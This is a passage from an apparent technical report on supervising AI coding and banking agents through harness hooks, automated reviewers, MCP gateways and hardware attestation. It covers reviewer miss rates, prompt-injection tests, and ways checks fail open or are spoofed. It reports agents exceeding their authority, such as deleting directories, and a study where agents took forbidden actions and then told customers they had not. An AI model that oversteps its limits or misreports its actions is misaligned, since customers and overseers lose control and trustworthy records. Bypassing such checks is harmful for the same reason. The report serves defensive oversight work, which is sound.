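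A person who approves the command may know something that nobody wrote down, for example that the release team archived last month's builds elsewhere. The harness can wait an hour for the answer, because nothing runs in the meantime.

A sandbox limits what the command can do, however it is written. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default Codex can write only inside its current workspace and has no network access. Codex needs approval to delete anything in `/data` if the customer starts it in `/srv/app`. If the customer starts it in `/data`, the builds are part of the workspace, so the deletion would normally run without review.

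After a tool call, the harness can log the outcome. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Claude Code can export its activity to the customer's own monitoring system, including an event that records whether a setting, a hook or a person decided each tool call. Codex can export similar events, with a snippet of each result, but this is off by default. `rm -rf` prints nothing when it succeeds, so a second hook could list `/data` after the call and record what is left.

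### How often the reviewers are right

OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode is Auto-review, in which a second agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

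A reviewer that denies few actions is convenient, but it may still miss actions it should catch. Both companies have also published tests on dangerous actions, including a study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that compared auto mode with people.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, earlier version | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
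| Claude Code, earlier version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| People, August 2026 | The same 1,053 commands | 86.4% |

The earlier Claude Code reviewer worked in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls, and a slower check that reasoned about the flagged calls cut false alarms to 0.4%. But the slower check also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the miss rate on the 52 real ones from 6.6% to 17%. With about nine misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it, which is an easy mistake to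 make with a request like "Free some disk space".

For the comparison with people, Anthropic hired professional testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer on a production server. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so it seems better to ask them about a few large decisions than about every command.

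Results can be far worse on other tests. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the agent's authority. The scenarios varied in how much an action could affect and how risky its environment was, and Claude Opus judged the results with human checks. The miss rate depends heavily on where the judge draws the line on authority, and the agent ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6. Still, the published miss rates may not hold for a customer's own work.

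### The four measures at this position

For trusted monitoring, the harness provides access to the machine, but not to the agent's full reasoning, its activations or other customers' traffic. A provider-built harness can partly combine monitoring from the provider's side and the customer's side. In auto mode, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them, while the customer's hooks and rules run in the harness.

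Action blocking is stronger here because the harness can refuse a command proposed by any company's model, though not one that an employee types by hand. The customer also has to decide what happens if the check breaks. Ferrando calls a system fail-open if it then lets the action through and fail-closed if it defaults to the safe option. Codex's reviewer fails closed, so the action doesn't run if the review crashes or times out.

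The harness could resample by discarding a suspicious response and sending the same request again. Claude Code and Codex instead tell the model why the reviewer refused an action and let it try another approach. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable approach more than half the time. But as with redraws at the API, each new attempt is another chance for a dangerous action to get past the reviewer. If the reviewer had an independent 17% chance of missing each of three dangerous attempts, at least one would get through about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Claude Code stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session.

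For deferral, the customer can choose any model it has access to, including another company's, or hand the step to a person.

The harness can also undo some of an agent's actions, which the provider can't. It could move `/data/builds` to another disk for a week instead of deleting it, which frees the same space and keeps the only copy. OpenAI recommends frequent commits to version control so that people can roll back Codex's edits in small steps. Neither method helps with an email the agent has already sent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public documents and found recovery clearly described in only two.

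### An experiment with banking rules

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested how much the harness affects whether an agent follows rules. The agents worked in a simulated retail bank, with 13 tools for making changes, such as issuing a refund, and six for looking things up. The bank's manual paraphrased EU rules, including the 14-day right to withdraw from a consumer loan. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 episodes. The simulation never blocked a forbidden action, and a program scored what the agents had actually done and sent.

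The table gives the share of cases with neither a violation nor a wrongful refusal, for all four models together and for two of them.

| Harness | All models | Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline that runs the lookups in advance | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary tool loop | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Tool loop, manual available only by search | 87.3% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
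| Tool loop with a long customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Tool loop with a reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |

On average, the harness made little difference. This agrees with an earlier study Huyut cites, in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. But Qwen ranked first of the four models with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules, while DeepSeek V4.1 hardly changed. The test of whether harness effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, so the evidence that they do is only suggestive.

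The reviewer was a second copy of the same model, which checked every state-changing action and every message to the customer. It reduced violations in 624 episodes from 60 to 40 (33%), with 24 disappearing and four new ones appearing. Wrongful refusals didn't increase, though Huyut had predicted that they would. With the reviewer, the harness used about 1.8 times as many input tokens.

A reviewer that is a copy of the agent can share its weaknesses. On the 14-day withdrawal rule, the models were right 66.7% of the time with or without the reviewer, presumably because both copies miscounted the days. A few lines of code in the harness would count them correctly. The reviewer did help with claims about unauthorised payments, raising correct handling from 69% to 88%.

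In about 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. A bank that checked only its customer conversations would record these cases as correct refusals. The provider would at least have a record of the tool call. The true rate is uncertain because the customer's second message was scripted and written as if the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials.

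These models were moderately sized and ran with reasoning turned off, so stronger models may count days correctly and respond differently to the harness. The experiment is better evidence that a harness can change a model's compliance than of how much it would change a leading model's.

### Testing a model and harness together

Since a safety result describes a model in a particular harness, it can be hard to tell which of the two deserves the credit.

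Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against planted instructions, with 720 attempts in each setup. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With the permission checks off, the average success rate was 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore more than two thirds lower with OpenAI's reviewer, while Anthropic's reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results provide little evidence about which reviewer is better, or how either would do with the other company's model.

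To re-test a combination, a customer first has to choose fixed versions of the model, harness, instructions and rules. The customer then runs realistic cases with the tools connected to a simulated system, so that a forbidden deletion removes a simulated directory and no real data is lost. The customer should score the actions that took effect and count violations and wrongful refusals separately, since an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. A change to any part can change the result, so the customer should repeat the test after updates.

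Small tests can easily mislead. In the banking experiment, the reviewer removed an average of six violations per model and added one. A bank that tested one model on 156 cases and got that result couldn't conclude much, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. A provider could supply test cases, but its customers would have to run them because the provider doesn't have their harnesses.

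### Who can switch the checks off

Many developers switch off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. In that mode, Claude Code asks only before deleting the root or home directory, so it would delete `/data/builds` without asking. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Most of those rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on.

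An administrator can take the choice away from individual developers. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes company policies that override personal settings and can disable the bypass mode. Developers also can't turn off hooks that the company installs this way. OpenAI applies a similar policy to its own staff, permitting only read-only and workspace-limited sandboxes, according to *running codex safely*.

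The provider can deliver these policies without controlling them. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes a policy that a customer's account owners write and Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's servers. If the first fetch fails and no saved copy exists, Claude Code continues without the policy unless the customer has chosen a stricter setting. Claude Code also doesn't fetch the policy when the customer runs it through some other providers. A customer that builds its own harness has only the checks it writes or installs, and the provider has no proof that any of them ran.

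A well-meaning customer has good reason to keep the checks that protect its own work, because without them it could lose builds that its engineers would spend a week restoring. Automated reviewers that replace permission prompts also save time. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes for review, though more productive developers may be more likely to choose auto mode. But customers will probably turn off a check that interrupts people fifty times a day.

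### Harm to outsiders and legal duties

The customer has less reason to pay for checks that protect other people. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the examples of an agent that cancels another passenger's travel or sends a message in an employee's name. The company may have a complete log of the action, while the person affected isn't told about it and can't challenge it. Only one of the 63 documents clearly described a way for affected people to challenge an agent's action.

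Suppose, using invented figures, that one action in 100,000 causes a $500,000 loss and a check costs 10 cents per action. If the customer bears the whole loss, the check saves the customer up to $5 per action. If outsiders bear all but $2,000 of it, the check saves the customer at most 2 cents per action, which is less than it costs. Liability can restore the customer's incentive to run the check, but only if the victim finds out what happened and can trace it to the customer.

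The EU AI Act of 2024 requires monitoring, mainly for uses it lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must build in automatic logging and human oversight, and keep monitoring the system after release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Huyut reports that, after a 2026 amendment, these obligations apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

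The Act uses "provider" differently, to mean whoever develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit-scoring agent on a commercial API could therefore be both provider and deployer. If the company that hosts the model also developed it, that company has separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. For the most capable models, these duties include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

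The EU's high-risk rules cover few everyday agents. A bank's customer-service agent isn't high-risk in itself, according to Huyut, so its supervision rests on ordinary banking and data-protection law. An agent that clears disk space for a software company isn't on the high-risk list either, so the rules wouldn't require the company to log what the agent deleted. In the United States, the banking regulators' revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

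## Intercepting tool calls through the Model Context Protocol

A hook written for Claude Code won't run in a bank's in-house harness, so a company with five harnesses may have to write the same check five times. If all five send tool calls in a standard format, one checkpoint outside them can inspect every call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for how agents discover and call tools. The release announcement for the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software libraries, though automated builds probably account for many of them.

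### The deletion as an MCP message

In MCP, the client is the part of the harness that sends tool calls, and the server is a program that offers tools and runs them. The server can run on a remote machine or as a small local process that the harness starts.

Suppose the company that wants disk space freed runs an MCP server on its production machine. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. The harness includes these definitions in its request to the model. When the model proposes `rm -rf /data/builds`, the client turns the tool call into this message:

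```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_command",
    "arguments": { "command": "rm -rf /data/builds" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "cleanup-agent", "version": "1.0" }
    }
  }
}
```

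The server runs the command and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The text is empty, as it usually is after a successful `rm -rf`. Neither message goes to the model's provider, which receives only what the harness copies into its next request.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show its inputs before sending them. Both are marked "SHOULD" rather than "MUST", so a harness without any approval step can still comply. The Model Context Protocol overview tells applications to get explicit consent before running any tool, but also states that the protocol can't enforce this. A server can also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. Clients must treat these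 as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a gateway shouldn't allow a call just because the server describes the tool as harmless.

Authorization is optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Remote servers that use it generally follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting limited access through tokens. A token might allow an agent to read files but not change them, and a server has to reject tokens issued for other servers. Servers that the harness starts locally take their credentials from their environment instead. The `clientInfo` field can't replace a token because the client fills it in without verification, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns against relying on it for security decisions.

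Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says MCP is phasing out its own logging feature and suggests alternatives such as OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does. The July version also removed sessions, so each request is now independent. This makes servers easier to run, but a gateway can no longer use a protocol session ID to group the calls from one task. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says the overhaul shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

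### How a gateway handles the call

MCP has no built-in point at which someone can decide whether a call should run, as Microsoft noted in April 2026. A gateway adds one between the client and the server. The draft specification in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) would handle the deletion roughly as follows:

1. The gateway checks a session token that identifies the agent. By default, tokens expire after an hour.
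2. It looks up `run_command` on a list of denied tools, then on a list of allowed ones. If the tool is on both, the denial wins.
3. If the customer has marked the tool as sensitive, the gateway passes its name and arguments to an approval function, which might ask a person. A denial or an answer of "pending" blocks the call.
4. It checks whether the agent has used up its allowance of calls, by default 100 in five minutes.
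5. It forwards the call to the server or refuses it with a reason.
6. Before returning the result, it scans for planted instructions, leaked credentials, personal data and links that might carry data out. By default it blocks a suspicious result, but the customer can have it remove the dangerous parts or only log them.

The gateway records each decision with the time, agent, tool, arguments and reason. It records the scan of the result separately.

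The two lists match only the tool's name. `df -h` and `rm -rf /data/builds` both arrive as calls to `run_command`, so the customer can't use a list to allow one and deny the other. The approval function receives the command, but rules about a command's text are fragile. Replacing `run_command` with narrower tools, such as `disk_usage` and `delete_directory`, would be safer. The customer could then allow `disk_usage` freely and check the path given to `delete_directory` against a list of protected directories. But the agent could no longer run a command that nobody had planned for.

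MCP's July version puts the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway can run simple checks without parsing the message body. A tool's author can also have some arguments, such as a path, copied into headers. According to the release candidate's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. Otherwise, a gateway that read only the headers could approve one call while the server ran another.

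When Microsoft tested simply telling the model to follow the rules, the policy violation rate was about 27% in an internal evaluation with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. Fixed checks at a gateway don't depend on the model following instructions, and in Microsoft's tests they typically took less than a millisecond per call. But they enforce only the rules that someone has written. The specification's allow list is empty by default, which permits every tool not on the deny list, so a newly installed gateway may block very little.

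### When the gateway fails

Microsoft's specification requires the gateway to fail closed, so if it crashes before forwarding the deletion, the server never receives the command. But the agents behind the gateway also stop working. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time would be down for nearly nine hours a year, and some customers will be tempted to let calls through during an outage. A reasonable compromise might be to let through only calls to harmless tools such as `disk_usage`.

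The specification's version of failing closed isn't always safe. The gateway can check a public database for known flaws in the software that MCP servers use. If it can't reach the database, it must log the error and return an empty list, which Microsoft describes as failing closed. But the gateway also returns an empty list for software with no known flaws, so a policy that relied on the list alone would let a vulnerable server through.

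The gateway can also fail after the server has acted. If it blocks a suspicious result, the agent receives a denial even though the directory is already gone. The harness passes the denial on to the provider, which might then count the deletion as prevented.

If the connection breaks before the result arrives, under MCP the client resends the call as a new request with a new ID. Repeating a call that deletes a directory does no extra harm, but repeating a payment call could pay an invoice twice. A tool that makes payments needs its own identifier for each payment so that the server can recognise a repeat.

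### Restricting the server

A gateway inspects the messages sent to a server, but the server may not do what they request. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that appears to look up places on Google Maps but sends the request to an attacker's address. The call would look normal at a gateway. Many MCP servers run with all the permissions of the agent that started them, so a malicious one could also read private files.

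AgentBound limits what the server itself can access. A manifest lists the files, network addresses and secrets the server needs, much as an Android app lists its permissions, and an enforcement engine blocks access to anything else without requiring changes to the server's code. If the manifest for a cleanup server covers only `/data/tmp`, the command `rm -rf /data/builds` fails however the agent writes it.

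The researchers collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and generated manifests from their source code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied confirmed 80.9% as correct without changes. The rest needed correction, so someone should probably review a generated manifest before relying on it. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats. It added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond.

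These tests assumed that the agent behaved as intended and the server was the attacker. The same restrictions would apply if the model were at fault, but they can't prevent harm within the permissions granted. If the cleanup server's manifest covers all of `/data`, AgentBound allows the deletion. It also doesn't address attacks that only mislead the model, such as a false tool result.

### What the runtime-management proposal asks of vendors

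Some harmful actions look acceptable unless you consider what the agent did earlier. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but sending an email right after reading the records could leak them. As of April, Microsoft's gateway toolkit judged each call separately and couldn't connect the calls in such a sequence.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* would require products to make that connection. To comply, a vendor's product would have to:

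- intercept each action before it runs;
- keep track of the user's request, the earlier actions and the data the agent has accessed;
- compare the action with both the organisation's policy and the user's intent;
- allow, deny, modify or postpone the action, or ask for further authorisation;
- write a tamper-evident receipt that records the action, its context, the decision and the outcome.

The proposal treats the harness as possibly compromised because it processes untrusted text. It describes four ways to intercept actions: a protocol gateway, code added to the agent's software, operating system monitoring, and vendor-supplied hooks. Operating system monitoring could also catch a shell command that is never sent as an MCP message, but determining what the user had asked for would require context from another source.

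AARM is a specification by one independent researcher. It lists requirements for products but gives no evidence of how well a compliant product would work. Judging intent is probably the hardest requirement to meet, given how often the reviewers in the previous section misjudged what a user had agreed to. The receipts would be useful to a provider, but the customer would have to agree to share them.

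### Three places to intercept a call

| Position | Who runs the interceptor | What it can check | How the provider learns what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's network | The customer | Calls from every harness and model routed through it, plus facts about local machines | From the harness's tool results and anything else the customer shares |
| Tool's owner | The company that runs the tool | Every call to that tool, and its effect on the owner's system | From the harness's tool results and anything the owner shares |
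| Provider's API acting as the MCP client | The provider | The model's output, the exact call sent and the result returned | Directly |

A gateway in the customer's network can apply the same rule to models from several companies and, like a hook, can use local facts. Neither helps a provider much if the customer is the one misusing the model.

A tool's owner is often independent of the customer and can set its own safeguards. For example, a company that stores backups could hold all deletions for a week, whether a person or an agent requested them. MCP also allows a server to pause a call and ask for more information. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. But the answer comes from the client, so the owner can't be sure that a person gave it. The owner also doesn't see the conversation that led to the call, and it protects only its own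 tools.

The provider gets the call and the result directly only when its own API acts as the client. With OpenAI's remote MCP tool, the customer names a server in the API request and OpenAI sends the calls. OpenAI could then check the deletion command, block it, sample again or bring in another model before the server receives anything. It could also scan the result before the model reads it. The harness can't change the command or the result in transit.

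Even so, the provider sees only the result the server returns, which can be false if an adversary runs the server. The provider also can't reach a server on a private network unless the customer opens a connection, and many companies will be reluctant to do that for a production machine. The provider usually can't reach a server that the harness starts locally either.

The customer also loses some control, because its harness no longer handles the call and its hooks can't check it unless the API returns the call for approval first. The customer can still put a gateway in front of its own server. OpenAI treats remote MCP servers as third-party services with their own retention policies, so a server may keep every call a law firm sends it even if the firm has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with OpenAI.

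### Actions that don't pass through MCP

Claude Code and Codex normally run shell commands with built-in tools, so running `rm -rf /data/builds` usually wouldn't create an MCP message, and a gateway would have no record of it. A gateway usually wouldn't record a program contacting a website directly either. MCP alone therefore doesn't meet Ferrando's first condition for preventing unsafe effects, which is that every effect passes through a checkpoint.

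The customer could make the gateway harder to bypass by running the agent in a container that has no access to `/data` and can connect only to the gateway. The shell would still work for ordinary tasks inside the container, but deleting the builds would require a call to the MCP server. Security would then depend as much on the container and network rules as on the gateway, and the provider couldn't tell from the messages it receives whether the customer had set them up correctly.

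Generated code is harder to check even when it passes through MCP. If an agent sends a 300-line program to a tool that runs code, the gateway can inspect the text, but the files the program deletes may depend on data it reads while running. Restrictions on the process, such as a sandbox or an AgentBound manifest, work better because they apply when the program tries to use a file.

### Linking the model's output to the call that ran

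An MCP message doesn't prove that the model proposed the call. In most setups, the customer's harness builds the message from the model's output. A bug might change the path, a hook might rewrite it on purpose, or an employee might send a command with the agent's token. The gateway could then record a deletion by `cleanup-agent` that no model had proposed.

To investigate, the customer and the provider would need to match the gateway's log with the provider's. The model's tool call has an ID in the provider's API, but MCP doesn't require the client to pass it on. The MCP request has its own ID, which was 7 in the example. That ID only has to differ from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests, so another call could use 7 a minute later. Without a shared ID, they would have to match calls by time and arguments, which would help little if 500 agents all run `df -h`.

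The harness could solve this by copying the provider's ID into the MCP message:

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/toolCallId": "call_8f31",
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The first field is an invented extension, which MCP permits. The second is an optional field that the current specification reserves for trace identifiers. It contains one ID for the whole job and another for the current step, so logs from the harness, gateway and server can include the same IDs. The provider's logs could also be linked to these if its API recorded the same trace ID or if the customer's logs kept the provider's tool-call ID.

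Shared identifiers are easy to add and would help with most honest mistakes. But the harness writes them, so one that is faulty or built to deceive could attach a genuine ID to a different command.

A signature from the provider would be stronger. Let m contain the call's ID, the tool's name, its arguments, the intended server and an expiry time. The provider computes

s = Sign(k, m)

with a private key k, and sends s with the tool call. The harness passes both on, and the gateway checks s using the provider's public key. If the model proposed deleting `/data/tmp` and the harness changed this to `/data/builds`, the check would fail. The gateway would also have to remember which IDs it had already accepted, or the same signed call could run twice. And everyone would need to agree on an exact text format for the arguments, because JSON allows the same data in more than one order.

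A valid signature would show that the provider sent the tool call, but not that the call was safe. The gateway would have to reject unsigned calls, including those that a hook had rewritten for a good reason, unless the customer added a way to approve the changes. The provider still wouldn't know whether the command ran.

The MCP server could sign each tool result, and the harness could return the signed result to the provider, which could then check that it hadn't been altered. If an independent tool owner held the signing key, a dishonest customer couldn't forge the result. If the customer held the key, the provider could still use the signature to detect a harness that altered results by mistake, or a thief who had stolen the API key but not the signing key.

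No widely used standard seems to provide either kind of signature. Anthropic's signed reasoning blocks show that a provider can attach checkable data to a model's output, but they cover the reasoning, and Anthropic's own servers check them. Microsoft's gateway specification includes signed messages, which expire after five minutes by default to prevent reuse. However, both sides share one secret key, and the sender signs whatever message it has built. The gateway can therefore detect changes made in transit, but not changes the harness made before signing.

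MCP may eventually let a gateway verify which agent sent a call. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among its priorities, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. A verified identity wouldn't by itself show that the model wrote the call, or which harness passed it on. That would require hardware-signed evidence.

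## Proving to the provider which harness is running

Before a provider can rely on a check inside the customer's harness, it has to know that the harness contains that check. Usually the provider's only evidence is the harness's description of itself, which any other program could also send.

### Clients that identify themselves

According to Anthropic's *llm gateway protocol*, Claude Code starts the system prompt with a short attribution block containing the client's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. On direct connections to Anthropic, Claude Code also sends a header by default that can list which tool calls ran and how long each took. This list could help the provider distinguish a deletion that ran from one that a hook blocked. But a dishonest customer's harness could put anything in the block or the header.

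In January 2026, Anthropic acted against third-party tools, including the open-source coding agent OpenCode, that presented themselves as Claude Code. VentureBeat reported that the tools did this so that people could use them with a flat-rate Claude subscription, which cost $200 a month for the Max plan. One user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said the company acted because unofficial harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that it couldn't properly diagnose.

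The change didn't affect ordinary API keys, so developers could still use any harness if they paid for each token. The dispute was therefore mostly about price, but it shows why a harness's description of itself is poor evidence for safety purposes. The description is easy to copy, and the people with the most reason to copy it are the ones a provider wants to find. A provider can look for other signs, such as unusual patterns of use, but these also lead to mistakes. During the January change, Anthropic's abuse filters automatically banned some users' accounts, and the company had to reverse the bans.

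A missing description doesn't prove much either, because customers can turn the attribution block off. Anthropic recommends this when a gateway has to reshape the system prompt. In versions before 2.1.229, turning the block off could disable a safety check. The API declined requests to auto mode's classifier that lacked the block, so auto mode failed on every action it sent to the classifier.

Anthropic's rules on subscriptions have changed several times since January. In early April, it announced that subscriptions would no longer cover third-party harnesses such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent. People could still use them with an API key, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said that further changes were paused and that third-party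 apps still drew on subscription limits. Yet Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications. It also requires companies that include Claude Code in their products to leave the program unmodified, but Anthropic can't confirm from the text of a request that they have.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the operating system can't read or change what runs there. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code runs in a TEE, which someone elsewhere can check. It works as follows:

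1. An operator loads a program, f, into the TEE. The hardware computes a measurement, m, which is a hash of the program. If the operator changes one line of f, the hardware computes a different m.
2. The program takes an input x and produces an output r. It commits to both by computing d = Hash(x, r).
3. The hardware signs m and d with a key k that the operator can't extract: σ = Sign(k, (m, d)).
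4. The verifier checks σ against the hardware platform's published certificate. It compares m with the value it expects, and it hashes its own copies of x and r to see whether the result equals d.

The signature shows that a genuine TEE produced the statement, m shows which program started in that TEE, and d ties the statement to one particular output. The verifier can trust d only because m identifies the code that computed it, since a different program could have supplied any hash as d.

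An operator could also present an old attestation from before it replaced the program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) therefore includes a check that the attestation contains a fresh nonce, a random value that the verifier has just chosen. A value chosen by the operator's program would give no protection, because the program could have chosen it long before the check.

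### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) applies this method to agents, to help people who chat with an agent that someone else runs. The agent's developer may advertise a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's responses or tool calls, but the user can't tell whether the guardrail is running.

In their system, the developer loads an open-source wrapper program into the TEE. The wrapper contains the guardrail, and the agent's inputs and outputs pass through it. The developer loads the agent only after the hardware has measured the wrapper, so the agent's prompts stay private but are also outside the measurement. The wrapper requests a new attestation for each response, and the user can check it without contacting the developer.

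The researchers built the system on Nitro Enclaves, AWS's TEE, with OpenClaw agents that used GPT-5.1. To test it, they changed a line of the guardrail in ten trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification detected all 210 changes. This shows that the researchers implemented the checks correctly, but in these trials they didn't attack the hardware or look for a flaw in the wrapper.

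| What the researchers measured | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's response, chat questions | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Agent's response, factual questions | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |
| Content-safety guardrail | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Fact-checking guardrail | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 28% |
| Server cost per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 | 18.5 times as much |

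Each attestation took about another 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to verify. Response times varied a lot, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but the delay would be tolerable for most agents. Running the server continuously for a month would cost about $140 instead of $8, mainly because the whole guardrail runtime has to stay in the TEE's memory, which requires a bigger server.

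The content-safety guardrail missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 1 (best), was 0.56. A user could thus receive a valid proof that a poor check had run. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety. They also note that a malicious developer can study the guardrail, since its code has to be public.

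The content-safety model ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper sent text to it through OpenRouter's API. The attestation therefore shows which service the wrapper was written to call, but not what that service ran, so the user has to decide whether to trust the service.

### A construction for providers

Overseeing a split agent requires the customer to prove to the provider which harness it runs. By contrast, Proof-of-Guardrail lets an agent's developer prove something to users, and some privacy systems let a provider prove something to its customers. The construction below combines existing parts, but it is not itself a product or a published protocol.

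1. The provider publishes a list of approved harness measurements.
2. The customer starts its harness in a TEE, and the hardware records m. Inside the TEE, the harness generates a key pair. The private key never leaves, and p is the public key.
3. The provider sends a fresh random challenge, n.
4. The harness computes c, a hash of its settings and list of tools. The hardware then signs the report: σ = Sign(k, (m, Hash(n, p, c))).
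5. The harness sends σ to the provider with p and its settings. The provider checks the signature, looks for m on its list, recomputes the hash, and decides whether the settings are acceptable.
6. The provider issues an API credential that lasts 15 minutes and works only for requests that the harness signs with its private key.

| Part of the construction | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
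|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The hardware signed the report after the provider asked | Whether the program has changed since it started |
| Measurement on the approved list | The TEE started an approved build | Whether that build has flaws |
| Harness key in the report | Signed requests come from the program in that TEE | Whether the tool results in them are true |
| Hash of settings and tools | What the harness reported when it computed the hash | What the tools do when the harness calls them |
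| Short-lived credential | The harness passed the checks within the last 15 minutes | Whether it would pass them now |

The construction places the key in the report so that the hardware vouches for it. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), which describes signed receipts for single model responses, explains that otherwise another program could sign receipts with its own key and present them alongside a genuine attestation. AIR is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it expires in January 2027 unless its author renews it.

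The measurement m is the same for everyone who runs the same build, so someone who steals an API key could use it with their own copy of an approved harness. On Nitro, the attestation can also include values for the AWS role and the individual server. If the provider has registered these values for the customer's account, it can reject a thief who runs the harness elsewhere.

The harness could also sign a receipt for each tool call. If the model proposes `rm -rf /data/builds`, the receipt might record the call's ID and the decision "refused: no finished backup". The provider would then know that approved code had written the record. Tsyrulnikov requires that the key that signs receipts be used for nothing else, so the harness would need a second key, which the hardware report should also cover.

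Receipts alone don't show whether any are missing. But the provider has its own list of the tool calls it sent, and it could refuse to continue until it receives a receipt for each. It still wouldn't get a receipt for the last call if the harness ended the job there.

Renewal would take little of the provider's processor time. If 10,000 agents renewed their credentials every 15 minutes, the provider would have to verify 40,000 reports an hour, which would take about 200 seconds of processor time at 5 milliseconds each. Each harness would need less than half a second an hour to produce its reports. Producing a new attestation for every request instead would add about 20 seconds to a job of 200 turns.

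### What providers accept today

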